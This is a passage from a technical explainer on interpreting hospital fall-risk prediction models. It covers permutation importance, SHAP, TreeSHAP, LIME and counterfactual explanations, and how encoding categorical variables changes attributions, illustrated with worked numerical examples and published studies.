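$$M_j = E\big[(\pi(X)-\pi(X^{(j)}))^2\big]$$

Here $\pi(X)$ is the risk for a patient with variables $X$, and $X^{(j)}$ is the same patient with variable $j$ shuffled. If shuffling moves a patient's risk from 4% to 1%, that patient adds 0.0009 to the average. In this version a variable scores highly when shuffling it changes the risk a lot, whereas in the AUROC version it scores highly only if it helps the model rank patients correctly.

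A strong but rare variable will look unimportant under either definition. Only 75 of the Fukushima patients had a remote caring system, so shuffling that column changes the value for at most 150 people. The AUROC would barely change even if the system were a perfect marker of high risk.

Shuffling also creates patients who could not exist, such as one who needs full help to stand but no help to use the toilet. The training data contain few such patients, if any, so the model's predictions for them are close to guesses, which can push the importance score in either direction.

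A researcher can avoid impossible patients by leaving the variable out, retraining the model and comparing the two versions. This shows how much worse the predictions would be if staff stopped recording the item, which is useful to know before asking nurses to fill in another form. The method is slow, since ranking 172 variables means training 172 new models. The retrained model can also get some of the missing information from other variables. For example, the remote-care and bed-sensor columns from Fukushima are probably duplicates. If so, leaving out either one would not make the predictions worse, so both would score zero, even though leaving out both might make them worse.

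When Mordiffi and colleagues cut their variables from 2,539 to 325 and retrained the model, the AUROC stayed near 0.80. Most of the discarded diagnoses and drugs were therefore unnecessary for prediction, though they may still be associated with falls. Ganjkhanloo and colleagues' reweighted version of the Johns Hopkins score did about equally well with and without extra variables from the electronic record. Nurses' answers on the form may already have contained most of the information in those variables.

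Researchers often remove overlapping variables before ranking. Kang and colleagues dropped "needs help to move" from the Fukushima data because it overlapped with other measures of daily living, so it does not appear in their ranking, although it is one of the strongest predictors in the dataset. Of the patients who needed such help, 7.1% fell, compared with 1.7% of the rest.

### Several rankings of the same falls

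Choi and colleagues also ranked variables with a regularised logistic regression (which shrinks its weights to avoid overfitting), a random forest and XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. Stroke severity ranked first in all three, but it is missing from their final stepwise regression, which started with many variables and removed those that added too little. Ward type, alertness and whether the patient arrived on foot or in a bed probably carried much of the same information as stroke severity.

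Degenerative spinal disease had the largest odds ratio of any illness in the stepwise regression, but the researchers excluded it from the machine-learning models, listing it among variables with zero variance. Zero variance should mean that every patient had the same value, but some patients did have the disease, though it was rare. Albumin was among the important predictors in the machine-learning models, although its average barely differed between the groups (3.8 against 3.9). It is measured on a fine scale, and the extra cut-offs this allows may have raised its importance.

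The high ranking of medication is also suspect, because the researchers recorded fallers' drugs on the day of the fall and other patients' drugs at admission. Part of medication's apparent effect may come from having been in hospital longer, and none of the ranking methods can detect that.

Yang and colleagues applied five selection methods to their Chinese fall data. Three were versions of stepwise regression, which kept 15 variables each. LASSO, a regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, kept 19. The fifth method repeatedly dropped the least important variable from a random forest and kept nine. The final model used only the eight variables that all five methods kept, which were the random forest's nine minus cancer. All four regression methods kept benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, but the random forest method did not, so the final model left them out. That model includes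 no drugs, so its explanations would not show a doctor any medication to change.

The clot study found the same kind of disagreement in a much larger dataset of 132,330 hospital stays and 82 variables. Having a central line, a tube into a large vein, ranked first in both logistic regression and XGBoost but was not in the random forest's top ten. That top ten included oxygen saturation, temperature and chloride, all continuous measurements, as would be expected from the bias towards variables with many cut-offs. The disagreement could also arise because Ko and colleagues used different importance measures for different models, or because the models used the data differently. The three models had almost the same AUROC on later patients, between 0.886 and 0.894, so performance gives little reason to prefer one list to another.

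The ranking also depends on which outcome the model predicts. *Patient-Level Fall Risk Prediction* describes two logistic regressions from one hospital, one for falls in the first seven days and one for falls over the whole stay. Only six variables appeared in the top 20 of both, among them fall history and the patient's acuity score.

### What an expert's agreement is worth

Researchers often check a ranking by asking whether it makes clinical sense. Yanagisawa and colleagues asked two medical experts about theirs. The first said that specialists could reasonably accept all ten of the factors put to them, and that five were consistent with earlier reports: older age, cardiovascular disease, cancer chemotherapy, long anaesthesia and long operations. The expert thought that others were confounded, meaning that something else accounted for the association. Gynaecology, for instance, probably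 stood in for chemotherapy. The second expert doubted that painkillers and fever drugs were much of a risk in themselves, and suspected the pain and fever they treat. (This is confounding by indication.)

The paper and its experts gave sensible reasons why each group would fall more, but in the hospital's records each group fell less.

| Variable | Share of fallers | Share of non-fallers | Reason given for a higher risk |
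|---|---|---|---|
| Gynaecology | 2.2% | 10.0% | Side effects of chemotherapy |
| Ophthalmology | 1.7% | 8.7% | Poor eyesight |
| Cardiology | 6.4% | 8.1% | Drugs that lower blood pressure |
| Long anaesthesia | 7.9% | 14.9% | Complications |
| Long operation | 11.0% | 19.7% | Strain on the body |
| Independent in daily activities | 8.3% | 26.4% | Freedom to walk about |
| Painkillers and fever drugs | 6.8% | 8.0% | Pain and fever |

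About 0.3% of gynaecology patients fell, against 1.3% of everyone else. The most likely explanation is that many patients in the first five rows were fairly healthy people who came in for a planned procedure and went home soon afterwards. Kang and colleagues gave a similar explanation for planned surgery in Fukushima, which was also associated with fewer falls. Different papers therefore explain why surgery raises the risk of falling and why surgical patients fall less often, and both explanations sound reasonable.

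Chen and Xu (2023), in *Applying artificial intelligence to predict falls for inpatient*, report that 8.4% of fallers in a Taiwanese hospital had received chemotherapy, compared with 17.1% of non-fallers. These raw figures do not prove that chemotherapy is harmless, since patients admitted for a planned course may stay only briefly. But they do mean that chemotherapy cannot explain a high fall rate among gynaecology patients, because the patients who received it did not have a high fall rate. Chen and Xu make a similar mistake. They cite earlier research and name osteoarthritis among the factors most relevant to falls, but in their data only 0.5% of fallers had arthritis, compared with 3.3% of non-fallers.

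Importance scores don't show whether a variable raises or lowers the predicted risk, so readers can easily make the mistake of assuming a direction from what they already know. Choi and colleagues support the importance of albumin with studies that link low levels to falls, but their own regression weakly linked higher levels to falls.

Clinicians' agreement with a model's ranking is also weak evidence when their opinions are already in the data. *The Potential of AI in Nursing Care* reports a notable overlap between the top variables of fall models at two German hospitals and the assessments that staff there use, but the scores from those assessments were inputs to the models. In *Development and validation of interpretable machine learning models for inpatient fall events*, Shim, Yu and Hong (2022) found that the most influential predictors at Samsung Medical Center in Seoul were the number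 of medications, the number of nursing interventions to prevent falls, and education. Nurses would probably accept that list, since they had chosen the interventions for patients they thought might fall.

Experts also cannot tell from a variable's name when it was recorded. Yang and colleagues consulted clinical experts about their eight variables, and the experts changed nothing. But the nursing records came from a window that ran from a week before each fall to a week after it. Some Morse scores may therefore have been recorded after the fall, and a "fall in the past three months" could be the fall that the model was meant to predict. Mordiffi and colleagues treat a similar problem more carefully. Their two largest weights were for fainting and head injury, and they point out that a head injury may be the consequence of a fall.

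Experts can still recognise a variable that would not be available when the prediction is made, if they are told how the data were collected. They know what local codes mean, and could probably have spotted the odd bed-sensor counts in the Fukushima data. They can also suggest confounders to test. For example, the Osaka researchers could have compared gynaecology patients who had chemotherapy with those who did not, which would have been more informative than the experts' approval.

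The experts' agreement would be stronger evidence if they wrote down whether each variable should raise or lower the risk before seeing any results. Researchers could then show them the model's list with some of the directions reversed. If the experts find good reasons for the reversed directions too, their approval is not evidence about the model. The Osaka experts would presumably have written that long anaesthesia raises the risk, which the hospital's own figures contradict.

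## Dividing one patient's prediction among the variables

To explain why the model gave one patient a 15% risk of falling, a program takes the gap between that prediction and a starting point and divides it among the patient's variables. A ranking of variables over all patients cannot explain an individual prediction. The most common method for dividing the gap is SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. They adapted a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its players.

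### Averaging over every order

Suppose a model uses three variables: whether the patient needs help with transfers, such as moving from bed to chair (T), whether they take a sedative (S) and whether they are over 80 (A). All three are true of this patient. The predicted risk depends on which of the three the model is given.

| Known | Predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2% |
| T | 6% |
| S | 3% |
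| A | 3% |
| T and S | 12% |
| T and A | 8% |
| S and A | 4% |
| T, S and A | 15% |

The program divides 13 percentage points among the items. If it reveals the items one at a time and credits each with the rise that follows, the credit depends on the order. The sedative gets 1 point if it comes first (from 2% to 3%) and 7 if it comes last (from 8% to 15%). Shapley's solution is to average each item's credit over every possible order.

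| Order | T | S | A |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, S, A | 4 | 6 | 3 |
| T, A, S | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| S, T, A | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| S, A, T | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| A, T, S | 5 | 7 | 1 |
| A, S, T | 11 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 7.33 | 3.83 | 1.83 |

The averages add up to 13, as they must, because every row does. The Shapley formula gives the same result without listing the orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{K\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|K|!\,(M-|K|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(K\cup\{i\})-v(K)\big]$$

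Here $\phi_i$ is the contribution of variable $i$, $N$ is the set of all variables and $M$ is how many there are. $K$ is a group of other variables that the program already knows, and $v(K)$ is the prediction when it knows only those. The bracket is therefore the change in the prediction when variable $i$ joins the group. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $K$ come before $i$. With three variables it is 1/3 when $K$ is empty, 1/6 when $K$ has one member and 1/3 when it has two. For transfer help:

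$$\tfrac13(6-2)+\tfrac16(12-3)+\tfrac16(8-3)+\tfrac13(15-4)=7.33$$

Transfer help alone adds 4 points to the baseline and the sedative alone adds 1, but together they add 10, so 5 points appear only when the patient has both. In each order, those 5 points go to whichever of the two is added second. Each is second in half the orders, so each gets 2.5. The sedative's 3.83 is its own 1 point, the 2.5, and a third of a further point that appears only when all three items are present. A nurse who sees only the 3.83 cannot tell that most of it depends on the patient also needing help with transfers.

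The even split is a convention, because no data could determine which of the two items the 5 points belong to. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, asked 34 people recruited online to divide a similar gap, in which a patient's disease risk rose from 20 to 80 because they had both a cough and a fever. The most popular answer gave each symptom half of the increase. The two symptoms were interchangeable in that model, so equal shares were the obvious choice. The study does not show that clinicians would divide the points equally between a drug they can stop and a disability they cannot remove.

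Shapley proved that his formula is the only one that meets four conditions. The contributions must add up to the total. Two variables that always have the same effect must get the same credit. A variable that never has an effect must get none. If a game is the sum of two others, each variable's contribution to it must be the sum of its contributions to those two. Lundberg and Lee also describe consistency, which means that if developers change a model so that a variable matters more, that variable's contribution must not fall.

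The impurity scores from the previous section fail this test. Lundberg, Erion and Lee compared two small models. The first gives a risk of 80 to patients with both fever and cough and 0 to everyone else. The second is the same but adds 10 points for anyone with a cough. Cough matters more in the second model than in the first, but its impurity score is lower and falls below fever's. Ranking the variables by the average size of their SHAP values puts cough first.

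The proof assumes the eight predictions in the first table already exist. It does not specify how to predict a patient's risk when some variables are unknown, so developers have to make several choices to get those predictions.

### Compared with whom, and in what units

The 2% in the example is the baseline, the model's average prediction over a reference group. Suppose the developers had instead chosen a ward where every patient needs help with transfers but which otherwise resembles the rest of the hospital, giving a baseline of 6%. Transfer help would contribute nothing, because everyone in the reference group needs it too, and the 9 points between the baseline and the patient's 15% would divide into 6.5 for the sedative and 2.5 for age. The sedative would go from a minor reason to the main one, although the model, the patient and the prediction would be the same.

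Both sets of numbers are correct, but they compare the patient with different people. Sarpong and Commey (2026) make this point in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods for dividing a prediction among variables, and propose that studies report the reference group along with the other choices behind the contributions they calculate. A ward nurse might find the second comparison more useful, while a hospital-wide safety team would probably prefer the first.

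Resampling also changes the baseline, as in the earlier example of undersampling. Yang and colleagues duplicated fallers in the training data until they equalled non-fallers in number, so their model's average prediction is probably between a third and a half, far above the risk of an average in-patient.

The developers also choose the units. Converting the eight percentages to log-odds and repeating the calculation gives 1.28 for transfer help, 0.55 for the sedative and 0.33 for age. A real program would average the model's log-odds over the reference group, so its figures would differ somewhat. The contributions are easier to read as multipliers of the odds, about 3.6, 1.7 and 1.4. Multiplied together, they raise the odds of falling from 1:49 at the baseline to about 1:6.

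In log-odds, the three variables keep the same order, but the interaction is smaller. The combination of transfer help and the sedative accounts for half of what the two add together in percentage points, but only 18% in log-odds. Much of the apparent interaction in percentage points arises because the same increase in log-odds raises the probability more when the risk is already higher. Whether a sedative is "more dangerous" for patients who need transfer help therefore depends partly on the scale, and a plot labelled only "SHAP value" doesn't show which scale the developers used.

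### Filling in the unknown variables

A classifier normally needs a value for every variable. To get a prediction with the sedative "unknown", the program fills in values from patients in the reference group, runs the model with each and averages the results. The marginal version of this method takes values from the whole reference group, while the conditional version takes them only from patients who resemble this one on the known variables.

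The difference matters when variables are correlated. Suppose that of 100 patients, 20 need help both to stand and to use the toilet, 5 need help only to stand, 5 need help only to use the toilet, and 70 need neither. A model predicts a 10% risk for anyone who needs help to stand and 2% for everybody else, and does not use the toilet variable. The baseline is 4%. A patient who needs both kinds of help has a prediction of 10%, so there are 6 percentage points to divide.

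Now suppose the program knows only that this patient needs help with the toilet. In the marginal version it fills in "help to stand" from all 100 patients, and the prediction stays at 4%. In the conditional version it looks only at the 25 patients who need help with the toilet. Since 20 of them also need help to stand, the prediction rises to 8.4%. Averaging over the two orders gives these contributions:

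| | Help to stand | Help to use the toilet |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 6.0 | 0 |
| Conditional | 3.8 | 2.2 |

More than a third of the credit has moved to a variable that the model never uses.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that this is a mistake. In their example, two variables are always identical and the model uses only one, but the conditional version gives both the same credit. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output, so to find out what one input does, the program should change that input and leave the others as they are. This reasoning concerns only the model's inputs, so it does not require knowing what causes what in the patient.

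The objection to the marginal version is that it creates patients who could not exist, as shuffling a column does, and includes the model's predictions for them in the average.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, think the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a linear model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. When they included body mass index among the variables to be explained, the conditional version gave it credit although the model did not contain it. That would mislead someone checking what the model uses, but it could help a hospital that had removed a sensitive variable and wanted to know whether the others still carried the same information.

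They then tested each version on a task that suited it. In the first test, they ranked each loan applicant's variables by how much they raised the model's predicted risk of default, and changed them to the average in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was almost guaranteed, because in a linear model a variable's marginal contribution is its weight times its distance from the average, which is also the change that the test measures. In the second, more informative test, Chen and colleagues took gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking found more of the 40, since the model had picked a few genes from each correlated group and the conditional version spread the credit to the other genes in the group.

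A nurse who asks what the model used to reach its 15% prediction therefore needs the marginal version. The conditional version is closer to a list of which facts about the patient are associated with a high prediction. That may be useful for research, but it can show the nurse a variable that had no effect on the prediction.

Some researchers instead propose using only the orders that agree with what is known about cause and effect, as *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) describes. For example, age can make people need help with transfers, but not the reverse. If the program used only the three orders in which age comes before transfer help, the contributions in the first example would be 9 for transfer help, 3 for the sedative and 1 for age. The total is still 13, but the contributions are reliable only if somebody supplies the right causal order.

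### TreeSHAP and its shortcut

The program needs eight predictions for three variables, and the number doubles with each additional variable. Yang and colleagues' model has 17 yes/no columns (dummy variables for the levels of the original eight variables) and would need 131,072 predictions. The Singapore fall model, with 325 variables, would need about $10^{98}$. General-purpose programs therefore try a random sample of groups or orders, so their answers contain some sampling error.

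For models made of decision trees, Lundberg, Erion and Lee found an exact method, TreeSHAP, that is fast enough for routine use. It explained a prediction from a model with 1,000 trees and 100 variables in 0.08 seconds. A slower version, which handles one group of known variables at a time, is easier to follow. The program starts at the top of a tree. When it reaches a split on a known variable, it follows the patient's branch. When it reaches a split on an unknown variable, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training patients who went that way. It then takes the weighted average of the predictions at the bottom. TreeSHAP does this for all groups at once by tracking what proportion of the groups of each size would reach each branch.

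This "path-dependent" shortcut needs no reference group, because the shares are already stored in the tree. It was meant to approximate the conditional version, but the shares at each split depend only on the splits above it, so the calculation can leave out known information about the patient from variables lower down or in other trees. *Shapley Computations Using Surrogate Model-Based Trees* (2022) calls this the path dependency problem.

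The model of standing and toilet help shows the effect. A tree with a single split, on help to stand, reproduces it exactly. If the program is given only that the patient needs help with the toilet, it averages the two branches with weights of 25% and 75% and gets 4%, so toilet help receives no credit. If the tree instead splits first on toilet help and then, in both branches, on help to stand, every patient gets the same prediction as before. But the program now follows the branch for toilet help, where 80% of the patients need help to stand, and gets 8.4%, so toilet help receives 2.2 points.

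In *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, Filom, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023) built two statistically similar trees that give identical predictions. For a sizeable part of the data, path-dependent TreeSHAP ranks a different variable as most important in each tree. They also show that its values match neither the marginal nor the conditional Shapley values, however much data is available. In *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022) found in simulations that path-dependent TreeSHAP is highly biased when variables depend on each other, as those in hospital records nearly always do.

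TreeSHAP also has a marginal variant, which uses a reference group and gives both trees the same explanation. But it becomes slow when the group is large, and the software's documentation recommends only 100 to 1,000 patients. With 100, the baseline will vary depending on which patients are sampled.

The default variant has changed. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, describe the path-dependent variant as the default, while Filom and colleagues report that the marginal variant was the default by 2023. When researchers report only that they applied SHAP to a tree model, readers therefore can't tell which variant they used. Yang and colleagues, whose final model consists of trees, specify neither the variant nor the reference group in their methods section.

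### Reading the plots

A waterfall plot shows one patient's contributions as a chain of bars from the baseline to the prediction, usually with the smallest bar at the bottom. Bars that raise the risk point right and those that lower it point left. In the first example, age would take the risk from 2% to 3.83%, the sedative to 7.67% and transfer help to 15%. Only the two ends of the chain are predictions. For a patient about whom only age and the sedative are known, the model predicts 4%, not 7.67%. The order of the bars reflects their size, not the order in which the problems arose.

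Yang and colleagues show the same information for two of their patients as arrows, yellow for variables that raise the risk and purple for those that lower it. The first patient, who fell, had a Morse score of 45 or more. The other items are mostly absences, such as not using a wheelchair, not being bedridden, and having fewer than two catheters. SHAP can assign a contribution to an absence because it compares the patient with an average that includes people who use wheelchairs. This makes sense arithmetically, but "not in a wheelchair" is an odd reason to give a nurse for an alert.

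A summary plot shows all patients at once. Each row is a variable and each dot is a patient, placed to the right if the variable raised that patient's prediction and to the left if it lowered it. Dots pile up where the variable had a similar effect on many patients' predictions. The colour normally shows whether the variable itself is high or low, so Yang and colleagues could confuse readers by describing their yellow dots as high-risk values. If their plot follows the usual design, the yellow dots in the wheelchair row are the patients who use a wheelchair or are bedridden, and they have a lower predicted risk.

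The program usually sorts the rows by the mean absolute SHAP value, which ignores plus and minus signs. The mean of the signed values would be almost useless. Suppose a logistic regression gives "wheelchair or bedridden" a weight of −1.1. In the training data of Yang and colleagues, 192 of 719 patients were in that group, so each of them would get a contribution of −0.81 and each of the other 527 would get +0.29. The signed values average exactly zero, while the absolute values average 0.43. In a linear model with marginal filling, the signed contributions always cancel out over the reference group, however strong the variable is.

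Like permutation importance, the mean absolute value understates strong but rare variables. If epilepsy had a weight of +1.1, as strong as the wheelchair's, the 13 patients with epilepsy would each get +1.08 and everyone else −0.02. The mean absolute value would be 0.04, a tenth of the wheelchair's. Epilepsy would look negligible on a bar chart, but a summary plot would show a few dots far to the right. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues saw this pattern in a model of 20-year mortality, where many medical measurements had little importance overall but greatly raised the predicted risk of a few people.

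None of these plots shows whether the predictions are correct. A variable that pushes the predicted risk in the wrong direction for hundreds of patients will still have a large mean absolute SHAP value. But the same formula can divide a model's error, instead of its prediction, among the variables. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues tested this with a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take, swapping the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The swap was not visible in the overall error, but the part of the error assigned to one of those rooms changed clearly at that point. A hospital could use this method to look for changes in how its wards record falls, although labels that were wrong from the start, as those for the bed sensors in Fukushima seem to have been, would cause no such jump.

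### LIME and counterfactual explanations

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which is older than SHAP. LIME approximates the complicated model with a simple one that only has to match it for patients similar to the one in question.

The program first perturbs the patient, making many altered copies with randomly chosen items switched off, and records the model's prediction for each. It then weights the copies by how close they are to the real patient, using

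$$\pi=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D$ is the distance from the patient and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how quickly the weight falls off. Finally, it picks a small number of variables and fits a weighted linear regression to the predictions. The regression's coefficients are the explanation.

In the first example there are eight possible copies, if "switched off" means unknown, and their predictions are in the first table. With a very large kernel width, all eight count equally and the regression gives 7.25 for transfer help, 3.75 for the sedative and 1.75 for age. These are close to the Shapley values, though the simple model predicts 13% for the patient instead of 15%. With a very small width, only the patient and the three copies with one item missing matter, and the coefficients are 11, 7 and 3. The sedative's coefficient therefore nearly doubles because of a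 setting that the nurse never sees. The three coefficients now add up to 21 points, which implies a risk of −6% for a patient about whom nothing is known.

Lundberg and Lee showed that one set of weights makes the regression return the exact Shapley values. These weights force the simple model to match both the baseline and the patient's prediction. They are used in KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that works for any kind of model.

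LIME's answer also depends on the value the program substitutes for an item it switches off. Suppose that one patient in five takes a sedative and that the program fills in unknown values marginally. The 8% in the table for a patient with transfer help and old age is then a weighted average of 15% for the fifth of cases with a sedative and $x$ for the rest.

$$0.2\times15+0.8x=8,\qquad x=6.25$$

If LIME switches the sedative to "no" instead of "unknown", the prediction falls to 6.25%, and the sedative's coefficient at a small width is 8.75 rather than 7. Like marginal SHAP, programs that draw each variable separately create impossible patients.

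Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model curves sharply even near the patient, there may be no straight-line explanation that is faithful to it. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the altered copies and showing the result to the user. Their strongest argument for LIME is that it helps find errors in a model. A classifier that sorted messages about atheism from messages about Christianity was 94% accurate, but the explanations showed that it used words such as "Posting" from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. LIME would presumably have revealed just as quickly that a fall model was wrongly using the day of the fall.

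A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the patient's data that would change the result, such as bringing the risk below the alert threshold, rather than dividing the prediction among the variables. With a threshold of 8%, removing the sedative from the record would be enough in this example, because the model predicts 6.25% without it. Subtracting the sedative's SHAP value of 3.83 points from 15% would leave 11.17%, still above the threshold. The results differ because the SHAP value is an average over situations in which the other facts may be unknown, while the counterfactual holds those facts fixed. A counterfactual is therefore better for finding out what the model would predict after a specific change, but it does not show how much each variable contributed. A patient may also have several counterfactuals. Removing the need for transfer help could bring the risk below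 8% as well, so developers have to decide which variables a program may change. As with the walking aid, the 6.25% is the model's prediction for a different record, not a forecast of what stopping the drug would do for this patient.

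## Categorical variables: departments, diagnosis codes and graded scales

The worked examples so far have used yes/no facts, such as whether a patient takes a sedative. Hospital records also contain categorical variables, which have several possible values, or levels. A patient has a department, a set of diagnosis codes, and perhaps a care score of 0, 1 or 2. Most classifiers accept only numbers, so developers have to encode the levels. The choice of encoding can change the contributions shown to clinicians even when every patient's prediction stays the same.

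### One variable in several columns

Developers often encode a categorical variable as yes/no columns, called dummy variables. One-hot encoding uses a column for every level. Alternatively, developers leave out one level, the reference level, and a patient in that level has 0 in all of the variable's columns. In a logistic regression, each column's weight then compares its level with the reference level.

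Suppose that 50% of a hospital's patients are in general medicine, 30% in surgery and 20% in neurology. With general medicine as the reference level, the weights are −0.5 for surgery and +0.7 for neurology, in log-odds. If the developers make neurology the reference level instead, the weights become −0.7 for general medicine and −1.2 for surgery, and every prediction stays the same. With marginal filling, a column's contribution is again its weight times its distance from the average, so a patient in general medicine gets these contributions:

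| Reference level | First column | Second column | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| General medicine | Surgery: +0.15 | Neurology: −0.14 | +0.01 |
| Neurology | General medicine: −0.35 | Surgery: +0.36 | +0.01 |

Being in general medicine barely affects this patient's risk, but with neurology as the reference level, a nurse would see two fairly large bars that cancel out. The absolute values of the bars add up to 0.29 with one coding and 0.71 with the other.

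One-hot encoding can also make an explanation list the same information twice. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, give the example of a model that predicts a low risk of lung cancer. The explanation may list "smoker = no" (value 1) and "smoker = yes" (value 0) as separate reasons. It may also give one a large contribution and the other a small one, although both columns carry the same information.

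### Graded scales

The nursing scores that Nishino and colleagues used are ordered: 0 for no help, 1 for partial help and 2 for full help. For transfers, 73% of their patients scored 0, 19% scored 1 and 8% scored 2. A logistic regression that treats the score as a number gives it a single weight, so compared with no help, full help adds exactly twice as much to the log-odds as partial help. With a weight of 0.4, the contributions relative to the average score of 0.34 would be −0.14 for no help, +0.26 for partial help and +0.66 for full help.

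The risk of falling may not rise in equal steps along a graded scale. Patients who need full help (score 2) may fall less often than those who need partial help (score 1), because they seldom get up alone. A single weight would then understate the risk at score 1 and overstate it at score 2. Dummy variables avoid this but split the scale into several contributions. A tree model can separate 0 from 1 and then 1 from 2, so it can follow an uneven pattern while the scale stays in one column. An ordered number is therefore probably the best choice for graded scales in tree models.

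Nishino and colleagues also gave their models the total nursing score, which includes the transfer score. The contribution listed for transfers may therefore be too small, as with the walking aid and the Morse score.

Other hospitals' scales lost information before they reached the model. Yanagisawa and colleagues had only a flag for whether staff allowed a patient to move freely around the Osaka hospital, so patients who were slightly unsteady were grouped with those who could not leave their beds. In Singapore, Mordiffi and colleagues converted surgical complexity, graded from 1A to 7C, into a number between 0 and 1, which assumes that the step from 1A to 1B matters as much as the step from 6C to 7A. They entered missing surgical information as 0, so a patient who had a minor operation may look almost the same as one who had none.

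Developers sometimes do the reverse and turn a number into bands. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest on US census data to predict high incomes, then left the model unchanged and replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age band. With three bands of equal width, everyone under 41.3 was given an age of 29.2. Patel explained the predictions for 120 people under six bandings, and the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of them. But 45% to 94%, depending on the banding, kept the same predicted class and had a large change in the SHAP value for age. The order of the variables hardly changed.

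This was a result of the banding, not a fault in SHAP. Patel proved that, for KernelSHAP, banding gives exactly the same result as explaining the original model with rounded ages for both the patient and the reference group. A 40-year-old's contribution for age would be that of somebody aged 29.2.

### Letting the program handle categories

CatBoost, a gradient boosting program, can take a category directly and convert it into a number itself. It puts the training patients in random order and replaces each one's department with the share of earlier patients in that department who fell, adjusted slightly towards a starting value. If 3 of 40 earlier neurology patients fell, and the starting value is 2.6% with the weight of one patient, the result is

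$$\frac{3+0.026}{40+1}=7.4\%$$

CatBoost encodes each patient's department using only the outcomes of earlier patients, to prevent leakage. Otherwise, a department with a single patient would be encoded as that patient's own outcome.

The department now occupies one column and gets one contribution, which mostly reflects how often its previous patients fell. The nurses there probably know this already. The numbers for small departments are also unreliable. If a department had only one earlier patient and that patient fell, the formula gives 51%.

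Nishino and colleagues compared four models, including CatBoost, but do not say whether CatBoost treated the care scores as categories. CatBoost probably treated them as numbers, because the study also used SMOTE, which can create fractional values such as a transfer score of 0.3.

### Why the dummies do not add up

A clinician usually wants one figure for each variable, so developers often add up the SHAP values of a categorical variable's dummy variables. Amoukou and colleagues call this practice "generally not justified and false", and Filom and colleagues, in *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models*, call it a common misconception.

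Suppose a model predicts a patient's risk of falling from whether they need help with transfers and how many high-risk drugs, such as sedatives, they take.

| | No high-risk drug | One | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| No transfer help | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Transfer help | 4% | 8% | 14% |

The model is a single decision tree with three columns: "transfer help", "one drug" and "two or more drugs". Taking no high-risk drug is the reference level. The tree tests "two or more drugs" before "one drug".

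The model predicts a 14% risk of falling for the patient, who needs transfer help and takes two high-risk drugs. To keep the arithmetic short, the reference group is a single person who does not need transfer help and takes one high-risk drug. The prediction for that person, the baseline, is 2%, which leaves 12 percentage points to divide among the variables.

If the program treats the drugs as one variable, there are only two orders in which to change the variables. Changing transfer help first adds 6 points (from 2% to 8%), and changing the drugs then adds another 6. Changing the drugs first adds nothing, and transfer help then adds all 12. The averages are 9 points for transfer help and 3 for the drugs.

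With separate dummies, there are three items to change and six possible orders.

| Order | Transfer help | "One drug" | "Two or more" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer, one, two or more | 6 | −4 | 10 |
| Transfer, two or more, one | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| One, transfer, two or more | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| One, two or more, transfer | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Two or more, transfer, one | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Two or more, one, transfer | 12 | 0 | 0 |
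| Average | 8.33 | −0.67 | 4.33 |

The two dummies add up to 3.67 instead of 3. Transfer help also drops from 9 to 8.33, although its own encoding is unchanged, and adding up the dummies cannot correct that drop.

The discrepancy arises because the program changes the flags one at a time, which creates combinations that neither the patient nor the reference person has. If it switches "one drug" off first, the result is someone who takes no high-risk drugs. If it switches "two or more" on first, the result is someone who takes exactly one high-risk drug and also at least two. That is impossible, but the tree still gives a prediction, which is 14% if the person needs transfer help.

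The impossible patient's risk is 14% only because the tree tests "two or more" first. If it tested "one drug" first, that risk would be 8%, and the prediction for every real patient would stay the same. The contributions would then be +7.33 for transfer help, +1.33 for "one drug" and +3.33 for "two or more". "One drug" would change from lowering the risk to raising it, and the dummies would add up to 4.67. No hospital data could show which tree is right, because the two differ only in their prediction for a patient who cannot exist.

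Conditional SHAP avoids impossible patients, but the sum of the dummies' values can still be wrong, because splitting a variable in two changes the number of orders in which variables can be added. The error may be small. If half the patients need transfer help, and a third are at each drug level whether or not they need help, the conditional value for transfer help is 4.67 with the drugs as one variable and 4.69 with separate dummies.

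Adding up the dummies' contributions gives the right answer if the categorical variable does not interact with any others and the filling is marginal. In the example with three departments above, each column's contribution was the same in every order, so the sum was 0.01 with either coding. The shortcut is safe for a logistic regression explained in log-odds. It can fail for tree models, which usually contain interactions, and for explanations in percentages, because converting from log-odds creates interactions.

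Amoukou and colleagues tested the practice on simulated data for which they could calculate the correct values. Their model had three continuous variables and a categorical variable with three levels, and the weights of the continuous variables depended on the level. In one simulated case, the sign of the categorical variable's total changed between dummy and one-hot encoding and was often wrong. The contributions of the continuous variables also changed. Across 1,000 further cases, the errors could be very large, and in this example they were much larger with dummy encoding than with one-hot encoding. This was a severe test because the model consisted entirely of interactions with the categorical variable.

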